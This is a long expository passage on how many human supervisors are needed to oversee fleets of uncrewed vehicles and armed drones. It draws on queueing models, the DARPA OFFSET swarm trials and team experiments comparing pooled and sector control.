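For a single supervisor whose calls last a minute on average, the average wait in minutes is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the supervisor is busy. The average wait is one minute when the supervisor is busy half the time, four minutes at 80%, nine at 90% and nineteen at 95%. Supervisors can't use a quiet minute to answer calls that haven't come in yet, so calls pile up when several arrive close together, and a busier supervisor has less free time to clear them.

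Reducing the number of supervisors from three to two makes the average wait nine times as long, or six times as long in the fixed fleet. With only one supervisor, 1.6 minutes of work arrives for that person every minute. In the fixed fleet, a third of the aircraft would be waiting at any given moment.

Short absences have the same effect while they last. If one of the three supervisors leaves to rest, or to talk through a strike with a chaplain, the aircraft soon wait as long as they would with a crew of two. With a fourth supervisor, any one of them could step out without raising the average wait above about 12 seconds.

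In practice the wait may rise even more steeply. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that busier operators also took longer to notice vehicles that needed them. Their simulation of supervisory control became more accurate when they included this delay.

The wait depends on the size of the team as well as the crew ratio. Six supervisors sharing 72 aircraft have the same ratio as two sharing 24, but their aircraft would wait 26 seconds on average instead of 1.8 minutes. Healthcare Economist's *queuing analyses in health care* (2020) describes the same effect in hospitals, where large facilities can run closer to full than small rural ones without making patients wait longer. A force that spreads out its control posts for protection, as Drake recommends, will therefore need more people per aircraft to answer calls as quickly, unless the posts share one queue.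 The drawback of the larger team is that all six people must be ready to take over any of 72 aircraft.

### The case for spare capacity

With three supervisors on watch, each is idle almost half the time. This lets them consult each other, although it looks wasteful on a staffing chart. In the example, both supervisors in a crew of two are free only 11% of the time, while in a crew of three at least two are free 49% of the time.

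Supervisors can also use spare time to improve a vehicle's work before it needs rescuing. Whetten and colleagues simulated an operator who could handle at most ten robots, and found that total work was highest with five. With five, the operator could return to each robot before its performance dropped to the minimum. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after the simulation cut the pair's output by 20% to account for communication.

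The simulation favours spare capacity in some ways. It assumes that robots get steadily better with attention and steadily worse without it, and it leaves out mistakes and the time people lose when switching between robots. As in the experiment, the pair also had fewer robots each. If a commander with two operators and twenty robots kept ten of the robots on the ground, no work would go undone in this simulation, but a mission that needs cameras in twenty places at once would lose a great deal.

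Whetten and colleagues ran the simulation because their experiment seemed to show unused capacity. In the simpler task, people working in pairs kept about 2.2 robots active and found 3.6 bombs per person, compared with 3.5 robots and 5 bombs for people working alone. The difference in bombs found was not statistically significant, but only eight people worked alone, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss.

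### What breaks the assumptions in combat

The queueing example assumes that calls arrive randomly and independently, that all supervisors are equally skilled, and that sharing the work takes no time. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in combat. If jamming cuts the radio links to all 24 aircraft at once, three supervisors who spend a minute on each will need eight minutes. The last three aircraft will wait seven minutes, compared with an average of 12 seconds on an ordinary night. An enemy who knows how small the crew is can cause this delay deliberately.

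Planners of driverless road traffic face the same problem. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a hypothetical United States in which all cars drive themselves and remote drivers help them when needed. If all the affected vehicles needed a remote driver at the same time, 19,072 drivers would receive 147,000 requests, or nearly eight each.

*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* calculates two staffing figures, one for the busiest moment of the day and one for a chosen level of reliability over the long run. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) relates the number of remote operators to the number of calls that arrive together. A military planner would similarly need to estimate how many aircraft one jammer or ambush can affect, and peacetime flying is unlikely to provide that figure.

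One call for an operator's attention can also lead to others. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation by US Navy researchers in which one operator defends an oil platform with uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. A boat goes to an unknown contact, and the operator uses the boat's picture to decide whether the contact is hostile. If it is, the operator assigns a submarine and later orders the attack. The researchers treat this as a network of queues, because a finished task can create another. If several contacts were hostile, the operator would therefore face decisions to attack while still identifying other contacts.

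Sharing a queue also takes time because supervisors must get to know unfamiliar aircraft. If this adds ten seconds to each call for the pooled pair, the average wait in the fixed fleet rises from 43 to 74 seconds. Callers wait 83 seconds with the sector team, whose members know their own aircraft, so the extra ten seconds remove most of the advantage of pooling.

The order in which supervisors answer calls also matters. Taking the shortest jobs first gets the most jobs done, and in experiments by Sycara and Lewis it led to fewer false identifications than taking calls in order of arrival. But on an armed fleet the hardest call may be about a doubtful target, and it could wait behind a series of minor route changes. Ranking calls by what could go wrong would be safer, even if it made the average wait longer.

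### What the models leave out

A queue contains only reported problems. If the software labels a fishing boat as hostile with high confidence and doesn't flag it for review, the calculation leaves out the error. Searching for such errors also takes time, and the 80% of their time that two supervisors spend answering calls doesn't include this work.

*Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that users with many robots can no longer tell which one needs them most. It proposes software that learns from a user's choices among a few robots and then makes similar choices in a larger fleet. This could direct a supervisor to a stuck robot, but the software would probably also learn to ignore whatever the supervisor tends to ignore.

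Another approach lets robots decide whether to request help. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models robots that either join the operator's queue or try to handle the problem alone, and it includes a penalty for failing without help. In an armed fleet, much of the harm from such a failure may fall on other people, and nothing obvious would trigger a request for help when the software has misidentified a target.

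The models also do not measure the quality of the supervisors' decisions. A single supervisor who approved every request after ten seconds, without really looking at it, could handle all 24 aircraft with an average wait of less than four seconds. Judged by waiting time, this person would appear to outperform three careful supervisors. Having a second person repeat every judgement would make waiting times worse, because it would give even three supervisors more work than they had time for.

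In the basic models, a supervisor works at the same speed throughout the shift, although fatigue could be represented as longer calls. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) developed a model that predicts failures of supervision in real time, which could warn a crew during a sudden rush. It still deals with the limits on a supervisor's time and attention. In all of these models, a supervisor who has just approved a strike is immediately ready for the next call, regardless of how the strike has affected them.

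## Experiments with one person supervising many vehicles

Queueing models assume that a supervisor notices each call and knows how to respond. Experiments can test this assumption, and researchers have put one person in charge of as few as three vehicles and as many as a hundred. The number varies mostly because the studies gave that person different tasks.

### Fifteen aircraft, or three

Porat and colleagues began with a narrow job, monitoring the health of the engine, radio link and other systems. Five Israeli reservists, with four to seven years' experience operating military drones, watched simulated aircraft in a mock control room. At first each had five aircraft and a paper checklist. The screen showed one aircraft at a time, and the operator compared 13 readings with the values on paper, which changed with the stage of flight. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, so checking all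 five would take 25 minutes. The operators found this exhausting in less than an hour and couldn't imagine taking on a sixth aircraft.

The researchers then improved the display in steps, at least a month apart, and tested the same five people each time. The table shows the main steps.

| Display | Aircraft managed | Time to check one aircraft | Time to spot a fault | Time to find its cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
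| Paper checklist | 5 | 5 minutes | Mostly late | 13 minutes |
| Warning flags, all aircraft on one screen | 10 | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 13 minutes |
| One icon per aircraft on a map | 15 to 17 | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Graphs of each reading over time | 10 | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | Usually under 5 minutes |

The map display also alerted operators when an aircraft strayed from its route, which cut the time they took to notice from three minutes to five seconds. With a similar display, they felt they were losing control when the 17th aircraft arrived. Porat and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 aircraft.

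The graphs gave operators a much better understanding of what had gone wrong, but the number of aircraft they could manage fell to ten. They focused more on finding causes and didn't have time to examine every fault. The limit of 15 therefore applies to operators who knew almost at once that something was wrong but needed 13 minutes to find out what.

Only five experts took part. They all used the displays in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it can't easily explain why they managed fewer aircraft with the last display.

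Controlling a mission was much harder. In the next study, ten experienced operators followed a car through a simulated city. They kept the camera locked on it 31% of the time with one aircraft and 42% with two. With two aircraft, the operator steered only one camera at a time, while software positioned the other aircraft to match. Operators often set one camera to a wide view and the other to a close-up without being told to.

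The same ten people then controlled three aircraft, one guarding a building, one tracking a suspicious vehicle and one scanning a shoreline. Each session lasted four minutes and contained eight events, no two at the same time. Seven operators gave up before the end, and the other three finished with only partial success. Porat and colleagues still give three as the number of aircraft one person can control, but this figure relies on a later study in which the operator had extra software aids for reporting traffic at a building and tracking suspicious vehicles that left it.

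In the illustrative room with 24 aircraft, each of the three supervisors has eight. That is a reasonable load if they only need to notice a failing engine. It is far more than most of these operators could handle if they have to interpret eight different scenes, as they would to decide whether a small boat is hostile.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The highest number of vehicles per supervisor comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested swarms of small drones and ground robots at military training sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied two commanders, who mostly took turns, during the programme's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

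The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. At the start of a shift, the commander launched a plan the team had prepared, then added orders, such as to survey the outside of a building. Software chose suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes. In Oregon State University's account, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments.

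On the day official visitors came, the team had 91 physical vehicles ready. The commander launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, and deployed 103 different vehicles in total after the team added 30 simulated ones. Fewer were active at any one time, because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the scenario's mock enemies disabled many vehicles.

Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and from the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these measurements into a score, and 60 or more counted as overload. The networks had been trained on data from a laboratory task that simulated supervising a single aircraft. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used an average from an older model for visual workload, although the job depended heavily on vision. The noise meter kept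 failing, and the team replaced the bad readings with random values from a plausible range.

With those reservations, 377 of 12,181 estimates (about 3%) counted as overload. The share was 16% while the visitors were watching. *GURU* cites the trials as evidence that workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold, while Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying it did so "just for a few minutes at a time". Both descriptions are accurate. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, which is a small part of a two-hour shift but much longer than the 15 seconds a Patriot crew had for a veto.

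The number of vehicles explains little of the overload. The shift with the highest share of overload estimates, 9%, had only 26 vehicles, all simulated. The longest period of overload came when the commander had 30 simulated vehicles and the team was struggling with a faulty radio network.

One commander recalled feeling "red lined" when the software could no longer be trusted to choose vehicles. In an early shift that mixed real and simulated drones, the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger staff nearby. Both commanders disliked selecting vehicles individually, and one said it left no attention for anything else. A person can direct a hundred robots as a group as long as the grouping software works, but has to handle each robot separately when it fails.

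### What counted as success, and who helped

Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but they analyse workload, not the quality of decisions. On the visitors' day, the objectives were to place every working vehicle in the launch area, deploy them all immediately and keep activity high for half an hour, which a commander could do without making any good judgements about targets.

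The exercise also avoided the hardest part of such a judgement, because the organisers marked buildings and boxes with printed codes that stood for hostile fighters, non-combatants, explosives and other things. A vehicle's camera read the code and the software looked up what it meant. In the illustrative control room, the equivalent would be a sign on the small boat showing whether it was hostile. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that error-prone recognition software might add to the workload. Commanders could have used live video to check, but in earlier exercises the team had found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were too poor and the radio links too limited.

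Other people also helped the commander by laying out the vehicles, changing batteries, watching for safety hazards and running the software that passed on orders. Someone walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive disabled drones. The commander sent the commands but did not decide alone what the swarm should do, because another team member chose which plans and orders to issue. The experimenter passed messages between the commander and the rest of the team.

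Another OFFSET team made this division of work explicit. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander set the objectives and revised the plan, but did not command the swarm directly.

Both commanders studied by Adams and colleagues had worked on the project since 2017, and they used the headset system for three to eight hours a week. Ordinary soldiers might need a lot of practice to match them. But the commanders also worked long days in an unheated building with unreliable equipment, which makes their performance more impressive. Although the trials are good evidence that an expert can direct the movements of a large swarm, they are poor evidence that one person can supervise its use of force.

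### When almost nothing happens

Supervisors can also have too little to do, because a fleet that works properly may leave them waiting for hours. According to their workload estimates, this never happened to the OFFSET commanders, because something always needed launching, rerouting or fixing.

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) tested people supervising simulated drones for four hours. According to MIT News, each participant monitored four drones and created search areas for them to investigate. The software scheduled the drones, sometimes imperfectly, and needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half of the time and found it harder to stay focused as the session went on.

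A supervisor who receives one request every half hour answers eight in a four-hour shift. In a queueing model this person is idle nearly all the time, so a planner might reasonably add more aircraft. More aircraft would shorten the quiet periods but also make a rush worse if several got into trouble at once.

Some participants performed well despite long periods of distraction. The second-best participant scored only 1% below the best while distracted for almost a third of the session, and the other four in the top five were distracted for more than a third. The second-best participant kept returning to the task at intervals, paying just enough attention to help the software when necessary. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently.

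Checking the screen every few minutes probably works better for some failures than for others. A supervisor can still answer a request that is waiting, but a wrong label may not prompt a request, and a strike can be over before the supervisor next looks. The scores also come from a simulation in which nobody could die, so they provide little evidence of how often a distracted supervisor would catch a rare and serious error.

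Researchers disagree about why attention fades, and *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes two explanations. Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and make them feel they have no control, so people doing real work with better equipment might stay alert. Warm and colleagues argue that automation turns an active controller into a monitor, making a loss of vigilance more likely however good the display is. If they are right, a crew that has given most of its work to software can't rely on better displays to stay alert.

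### When the software changes its mind too often

Automation can also overload a supervisor whose vehicles are all working well. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2013) studied people supervising a network of different vehicles while software replanned the mission at three rates. According to Porat and colleagues' summary, rapid replanning could cause high workload and ultimately worsen the whole system's performance.

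Suppose it takes 20 seconds to compare a new plan with the old one. A supervisor who gets a new plan every two minutes spends a sixth of the time comparing plans, but a new plan every 30 seconds raises that to two thirds and leaves only ten seconds between plans for everything else. The supervisor has to do this work even when nothing has gone wrong with any vehicle and the software has only produced another way to arrange them.

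The supervisor can save time by accepting plans without reading them, but then there is little point in asking for approval. Designers could instead have the software withhold minor changes, which would reduce interruptions. The software would then need a reliable way to tell minor changes from important ones, since even a slightly shorter route might take an armed aircraft over a village.

### How a supervisor falls behind

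Suppose one supervisor is responsible for all 24 aircraft, and one of them loses oil pressure. The supervisor opens that aircraft's readings and looks for the cause. Meanwhile, the other 23 keep moving, and their cameras keep picking up things the supervisor hasn't seen. The supervisor's situation awareness of those aircraft (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next) starts to go out of date.

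The software then proposes new routes for several aircraft and labels a boat as hostile. To judge the label properly, the supervisor would have to find the aircraft that saw the boat on the map, remember why it was there and look back through its pictures. Porat and colleagues cite research in which people who switch between tasks or video feeds can lose their bearings, and respond more slowly and less accurately. Accepting the label takes one click, or no action if the supervisor only has a veto. Earlier proposals were usually right, so the supervisor has little reason to distrust this one.

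Each proposal the supervisor accepts without understanding makes the next one harder to judge. After a few new routes, the supervisor may no longer know which aircraft are searching, which are returning and which are near the boat. Supervisors may carry on even when they know their information is out of date. During one OFFSET radio failure, vehicle positions were at least half a minute late. A commander said the team was "flying blind" and admitted that it kept issuing orders anyway.

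Eventually the supervisor sees that something looks wrong, perhaps because another camera shows nets and crates on the boat's deck. The supervisor then has to work out what the software has done, why, and whether there is still time to stop it. The reservists who watched health readings spotted most faults within five seconds but needed 13 minutes to find the cause. A supervisor with 15 seconds left for a veto may therefore suspect a problem with the boat but not have time to understand it.

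A bored supervisor can reach the same position without a rush of work, by looking away for ten minutes. These steps come from separate experiments, and none followed one person through the whole sequence. But they help explain why the people Cummings and Mitchell studied so often failed to notice problems when they had time to deal with them.

### Better displays, alerts and adaptive automation

Engineers can reply that these are design failures, and that one person could safely supervise more vehicles with a better system. The experiments support this for simple monitoring. Porat and colleagues roughly tripled the number of aircraft an operator could monitor, mostly by having software compare readings that people had been comparing by hand.

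Commanding a group instead of its members also helps limit workload. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2018 survey of research on communication between people and swarms, describes control methods with which workload stayed about the same as the swarm grew, because people did not need to give more instructions. This helps more with moving a swarm across a map than with approving targets, where the work still grows with the fleet.

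Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, recommend that software display the reasons for its outputs and a confidence level. They compare designs from existing research but do not test any on operators. Explanations could help a supervisor question a label, but reading them takes time, as reading the graphs did in Porat and colleagues' study. A force that adds explanations may have to give each supervisor fewer vehicles. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also describe supervision in which people review the software's actions afterwards, which can improve its later behaviour but happens too late to stop a missile.

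*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) had each participant complete two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts could help people who were distracted for much of the time, but might not suit people who could keep their attention on the task. A crew would therefore need to know how well the supervisor on watch could stay attentive, which may vary from night to night in the same person.

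Adaptive automation is meant to solve this by changing how much the software does as conditions change. Porat and colleagues cite research suggesting that it works better when designers fit it to the individual instead of the average person. They also describe an experiment in which pilots could switch between manual control and several levels of automation. The approach looked promising, and the pilots wanted more flexibility.

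Software can also make the change itself, using estimates of workload. Adams and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which this improved overall performance, but the experiment simulated supervising only one remotely piloted aircraft. At Fort Campbell, the same method had to work with broken sensors, and stress seems to have inflated its estimates of physical workload. Weapons add a further problem, because software that takes over decisions whenever the supervisor is busiest would have the most freedom when several things are going wrong.

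### Moving vehicles between people

In a crew with more than one supervisor, one can instead hand some of the vehicles to another. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied the effect of changing the number of vehicles. They showed 34 people, recruited online, a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the workload.

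When the swarm shrank slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to rate the workload the same as or higher than when the swarm had been the smaller size all along. Hunt and colleagues call this "workload residue". After larger changes the effect on workload disappeared, but accuracy fell when the number of drones rose by eight and improved when it dropped by eight.

If this holds in a real control room, taking two aircraft away from a struggling supervisor may bring little immediate relief, and suddenly adding eight may cause mistakes even if the supervisor could normally manage the new total. But the evidence consists of patterns in averages from two small groups, and the viewers had nothing to command. Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with unfamiliar problems. They also suggest that designers could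 use a large change to "shock" an operator out of the residue. That would be risky with an armed fleet, since participants described large increases as stressful and confusing.

The OFFSET commanders tried sharing a swarm in their final shift at Fort Campbell, although nobody had designed the system for two people. They divided their part of the town into east and west, like a sector team, and had 140 physical vehicles in the launch area, more than in any other shift. They could talk to each other, but neither could see the other's orders until the software had assigned them to vehicles.

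The team measured only one commander's workload. It never reached the overload threshold, and that commander said having a trusted partner made the job easier. But radio failures left both commanders waiting for part of the shift, which would also have lowered the readings. The other commander, who was responsible for the mission plan, found the work harder than usual. The commanders had to talk more, and when something happened near the boundary, it was difficult to tell whose order had caused it.

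## Experiments with teams sharing a fleet

The OFFSET commanders improvised when they shared a swarm, but researchers have run experiments that compared teams with lone operators and compared different ways of dividing a fleet. In these experiments, adding people helped when they had separate work to do and could easily tell what their colleagues were doing.

### Teams against lone operators

After testing lone operators, Porat and colleagues tested teams. The operators watched a building through the cameras of simulated aircraft, reported every vehicle that entered or left, and tracked suspicious ones. In the first comparison, six experienced military operators controlled two aircraft, either in pairs or alone. The lone operators started with the ordinary display. They then got software aids that the pairs never had, which could make one aircraft follow the other or move a camera through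 a list of points.

| Two aircraft | Two people | One person | One person with aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles leaving | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Missed vehicles entering | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Missed suspicious vehicles | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Reported the same vehicle more than once | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Time to settle into the mission | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

Pairs of operators missed about as much as lone operators did. The pairs found the mission calm, even boring, while the lone operators found it challenging but manageable.

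With three aircraft, the team missed about a third as many vehicles as a lone operator with the aids. With four, both lone operators and the team struggled. Lone operators felt lost, and some ignored the fourth aircraft. The team of four talked constantly, took a long time to coordinate and sent in many duplicate reports. The samples were tiny, and the four-aircraft comparison had only five operators, too few to form two separate teams of four.

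Porat and colleagues conclude that one operator does better when tasks are similar or the cameras cover overlapping areas, and that a team does better otherwise. The duplicate reports suggest that this is because a person who sees the same car in two pictures can tell that it is one car, while two people with one picture each may report two. However, none of the experiments varied the overlap while keeping everything else the same. The team of three also missed fewer vehicles even though all the aircraft in these tests watched one building.

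For practical use, they aim for two aircraft per operator, or three when necessary. The illustrative fleet of 24 aircraft would then need twelve operators, or eight if each had three aircraft. They accept six aircraft per operator for supervision of related areas, which would still require four operators instead of three.

They also tested a robot that crawled along a border fence at 7 km/h, meeting about 100 obstacles, hazards and faults in an hour. Six reservists worked in pairs, with one person driving and the other watching the fence. Pairs took three seconds to spot a hazard on the fence and missed 2% of them. Three people who did both jobs alone took nine seconds and missed 5%. But when those three only had to watch, they followed the cameras of five robots at once almost as well as a pair followed one, taking 4.5 seconds and missing 3%.

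Combining two kinds of work seems to have overloaded operators more than the number of robots did, which favors dividing a crew by job. If every robot still needs a driver, five robots would need five drivers and one watcher, or six people instead of the ten in five pairs. But the watcher has to tell a driver when to stop, which already caused delays in the pairs, and a watcher with five drivers would also have to alert the right one.

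### Work that extra people cannot speed up

Whetten and colleagues describe two limits on the value of adding people. The first is task saturation, when using more robots no longer improves the result. In the simpler version of their experiment, participants used six robots to look for 12 bombs in five buildings. Doubling the number of people increased the number of bombs found by only 42%. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to the small number of buildings, since adding a robot to a building that already has one doesn't speed up the search much.

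They call the second limit task diffusion, meaning that a task gets harder and less relevant the longer people work on it. In the other version, 65 mines lay hidden outdoors, mostly around building entrances. Clearing the entrances was urgent because the bomb-detecting robots had to get through. Once the entrances were clear, the remaining mines were scattered and mattered less. People working alone found 28 mines on average, and pairs found 30.5 between them, so the second person added only 9%.

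One partner often looked for bombs while the other dealt with mines, so the pairs weren't wasting half their effort. On average, the partner who found more mines found 26 and the other found four. Pairs that divided the mine-clearing robots more unequally also found more mines, with a correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect correlation). There was no such relationship for bombs. The experiment included only 16 pairs across both versions, so the exact correlation isn't reliable, but the pattern fits the result from the border fence.

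Both limits concern output. If the coast in the example has only one suspicious boat, a second and third supervisor can't find any more, so a measure such as the number of bombs found would show no benefit from adding them. But with only one boat to examine, they would have time to question its label.

### Sharing 24 robots or dividing them

Michael Lewis and others at the University of Pittsburgh studied how two people should divide a fleet. Each pair supervised 24 simulated robots searching for disaster victims, either as a sector team, with 12 robots each, or as a pooled team, sharing all 24. An operator who saw a victim through a robot's camera had to mark the place on a map.

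In the first of these experiments, participants set the robots' routes by hand. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lewis, Wang and colleagues, 2009) reports that sector teams did marginally better, searching more ground but finding no more victims.

The next experiment added software that could plan the routes. Two papers from 2010 differ on whether pooling helped. *Teams for Teams* calls the effects of team organisation "equivocal", while *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* reports results that favour teams that shared authority over the pool. A third paper, *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (2011), concludes that automated route planning improved performance but may have weakened situation awareness. *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012) adds that the 2011 paper found no significant difference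 in performance between pooled and sector teams, and slightly lower workload in the pooled ones.

The results conflict partly because the experiments compared different things. The favourable 2010 result does not appear to come from comparing pooled teams with sector teams. *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, by Wang, Lewis and Chien, gives a detailed analysis with the same conclusion, and all 30 of its pairs were pooled. Pairs that chose to share the robots did better than pairs that chose to divide them.

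The tasks also differed. In the 2009 study, the area covered depended on people setting routes, which is probably easier to keep track of with 12 robots than with 24. Software that plans the routes removes most of the advantage of having fewer robots. Pooled teams should benefit most when robots often need help, because whoever is free can respond. Wang and colleagues had expected the robots to get stuck in the cluttered building, but they explored it just as well without help.

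Pooling also caused confusion. Participants in pooled teams deleted nearly half of the marks they made, compared with about 16% in sector teams.

Automating the routes had a clearer effect than changing the team structure. Among the pooled pairs, those with automated routes found 15.9 victims on average, compared with 12.3 for those who set the routes by hand. They found no more victims per square metre, so the gain came from covering more ground. But they let victims pass through a camera's view unmarked about 70 times, compared with 43, and took 31 seconds instead of 19 to mark a victim after selecting the robot.

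Wang and colleagues interpret the misses and delays as signs of weaker situation awareness. Some of the misses have a simpler explanation, which they also acknowledge. Automated robots hardly ever stopped, so they gave people more chances to miss someone, while three or four of the 24 robots in the manual condition never received a route. People with automated routes also placed their marks more accurately, which we wouldn't expect if their awareness were poor. The result is still a warning for planners of armed fleets, because automation that lets cameras cover more can also increase how much operators miss.

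### Joint, mixed and split control

The pooled pairs received no instructions on how to organise themselves. Wang and colleagues found that some used joint control, in which both people managed all 24 robots, while others used split control, in which each person managed a separate group of robots. They describe the remaining, mixed pairs in one place as having a main operator and an assistant, and in another as alternating between joint and split control.

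Whether pairs split the robots or controlled them jointly depended on how the routes were set. With hand-set routes, nine of the 15 pairs split the robots and three controlled them jointly. With automated routes, eight pairs chose joint control and three split the robots. Perhaps people divide the robots when each one takes a lot of managing, and share them when the main job is watching the pictures.

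Joint pairs found more victims than split pairs and marked them more accurately. However, eight of the 11 joint pairs had automated routes, compared with three of the 12 split pairs, and automation alone increased the number of victims found. Even if joint control made no difference, this imbalance would put the joint pairs ahead by about 1.7 victims on average. The imbalance could also help explain why joint pairs missed more victims who appeared on camera.

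The number of victims found per square metre is a better comparison, because Wang and colleagues accounted for automation when they analysed it. The difference between the three ways of working was only just statistically significant, and they interpret it as favouring joint control. Pairs also chose their own method, so joint control may have attracted people who already worked well together, and it might not have the same effect on strangers ordered to use it.

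### Pools, sectors and prompts

*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) reports a later experiment that used the same simulation to compare pools and sectors directly. The 48 participants worked in 24 pairs, 20 of them pairs of strangers. Software steered the robots, but participants could take over by hand. Each member of a pooled team saw all 24 camera feeds, while each member of a sector team saw 12 and could see their partner's robots only as positions on a map. Everyone sat in the same room and could talk freely.

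After 15 minutes of training, each pair completed three 25-minute sessions. One session had no prompts to switch robots. In another, the software used a message and a beep to suggest switching after 30 seconds with the same robot, and participants could ignore the suggestion. In the third, the software gave the same prompt and then switched the participant to a random robot five seconds later.

Pooled and sector teams didn't differ significantly in the number of victims they found, missed or marked in the wrong place. But people in pooled teams reported a lower workload, especially in effort and frustration. This difference was small for the average person and clearer for the more heavily loaded partner in each pair.

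Pooled pairs also talked more than sector pairs, averaging 178 seconds per session (about 12% of the session) compared with 53 seconds (4%). Gao and colleagues suggest that people in sector teams instead spent the time steering robots by hand, which they did for almost two minutes longer per session. The amount of talk varied widely, and some pairs never spoke.

Pooled pairs that talked more made fewer errors, and Gao and colleagues think this is because partners were correcting each other. Pooled pairs also deleted more marks, 8.3 per session compared with 6.0, but this difference could be due to chance. Talk may well have prevented errors, but pairs that were coping well may also have had more time to talk. Sector teams showed no such relationship; their members could not see each other's pictures and so had less to correct.

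The prompts made no overall difference to the number of victims found. Without them, sector teams took an average of 103 seconds to mark a victim's location after the victim appeared on camera. The optional prompt cut this delay to 88 seconds, while the forced switch increased it to 129, perhaps because people needed time to work out where the new robot was. The prompts had no significant effect on the delay in pooled teams, where one partner could respond to a victim while the other was busy with a robot elsewhere.

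### Did the partners back each other up?

Gao and colleagues infer backup behaviour from two differences between pooled and sector teams. In pooled teams, the busier partner reported a lower workload, and the two partners differed more in how many victims they found. Both would happen if the more capable partner took on some of the other's work.

This evidence is good but indirect. A quick operator in a pooled team can also find more victims by getting to them first, without noticing that the partner needs help. The lower workload is harder to explain this way if the slower partner felt pressure to keep up, but the experimenters don't report how often anyone deliberately helped.

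They also built a queueing simulation of the teams, in which victims who appear on camera leave the queue if nobody responds in time. A person who comes across an earlier error has some chance of correcting it. In a pooled team, that chance is higher if the partners are talking, but talking takes time away from other victims.

After 1,000 runs for each condition, the simulated numbers of victims found, missed and wrongly marked did not differ significantly from those in the experiment. Gao and colleagues state that including backup behaviour significantly improved the model, but they don't show how well the model performed without it. They also used data from the experiment to set up the model, so the match doesn't show that the model would predict a new crew's behaviour.

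The model is more useful for exploring when backup matters. Gao and colleagues multiplied the time one partner needed for each victim by up to six. In the sector team, the slow partner ended up busy for about three times as long as the other, compared with about one and a half times as long in the pooled team. The number of missed victims also rose more slowly in the pooled team.

Pooling also helped when one half of the robots found most of the victims, but backup had little value when victims were evenly spread. If one partner sometimes sat idle instead of helping, a sector team could share the work more equally, because the other partner couldn't take over the idle one's share. Gao and colleagues cite experiments in which backup did harm because the helpers neglected their own tasks.

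In the room with 24 aircraft, failures and suspicious boats are unlikely to be evenly divided between the three supervisors, so this result favours letting them help one another. Some of the pooled pairs divided the robots by number or location at the start, or announced which robot they were taking, but could still take over each other's robots when necessary. The experimenters didn't test this as a separate arrangement, but it seems a sensible default for a crew whose members can see one another's screens.

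### Teams of three

Members of larger teams can interfere with one another in more ways. In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey report two experiments in which three people controlled nine simulated vehicles. Unknown contacts appeared on a map, and a scout vehicle had to identify each one as friendly or a threat. Another vehicle then dropped aid to friendly contacts or attacked threats. The participants communicated by typed messages.

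In the first experiment, ten teams tried two ways of sharing their vehicles. In some sessions each person controlled all the vehicles of one type, as one partner often did with the mine-clearing robots. In the others, each person had one vehicle of every type and could handle a contact from start to finish. Dividing the vehicles by type worked better when a new contact appeared every 30 seconds, while giving everyone one of each worked better when contacts arrived in two bursts. Gao and colleagues also report that division by type was faster overall, but that claim may not be reliable because the test statistic they print is too small for the significance level beside it.

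The flexible teams wasted effort by sending more than one vehicle to the same contact almost 17 times per session, although each session had only 16 contacts. The teams divided by type did this about ten times per session.

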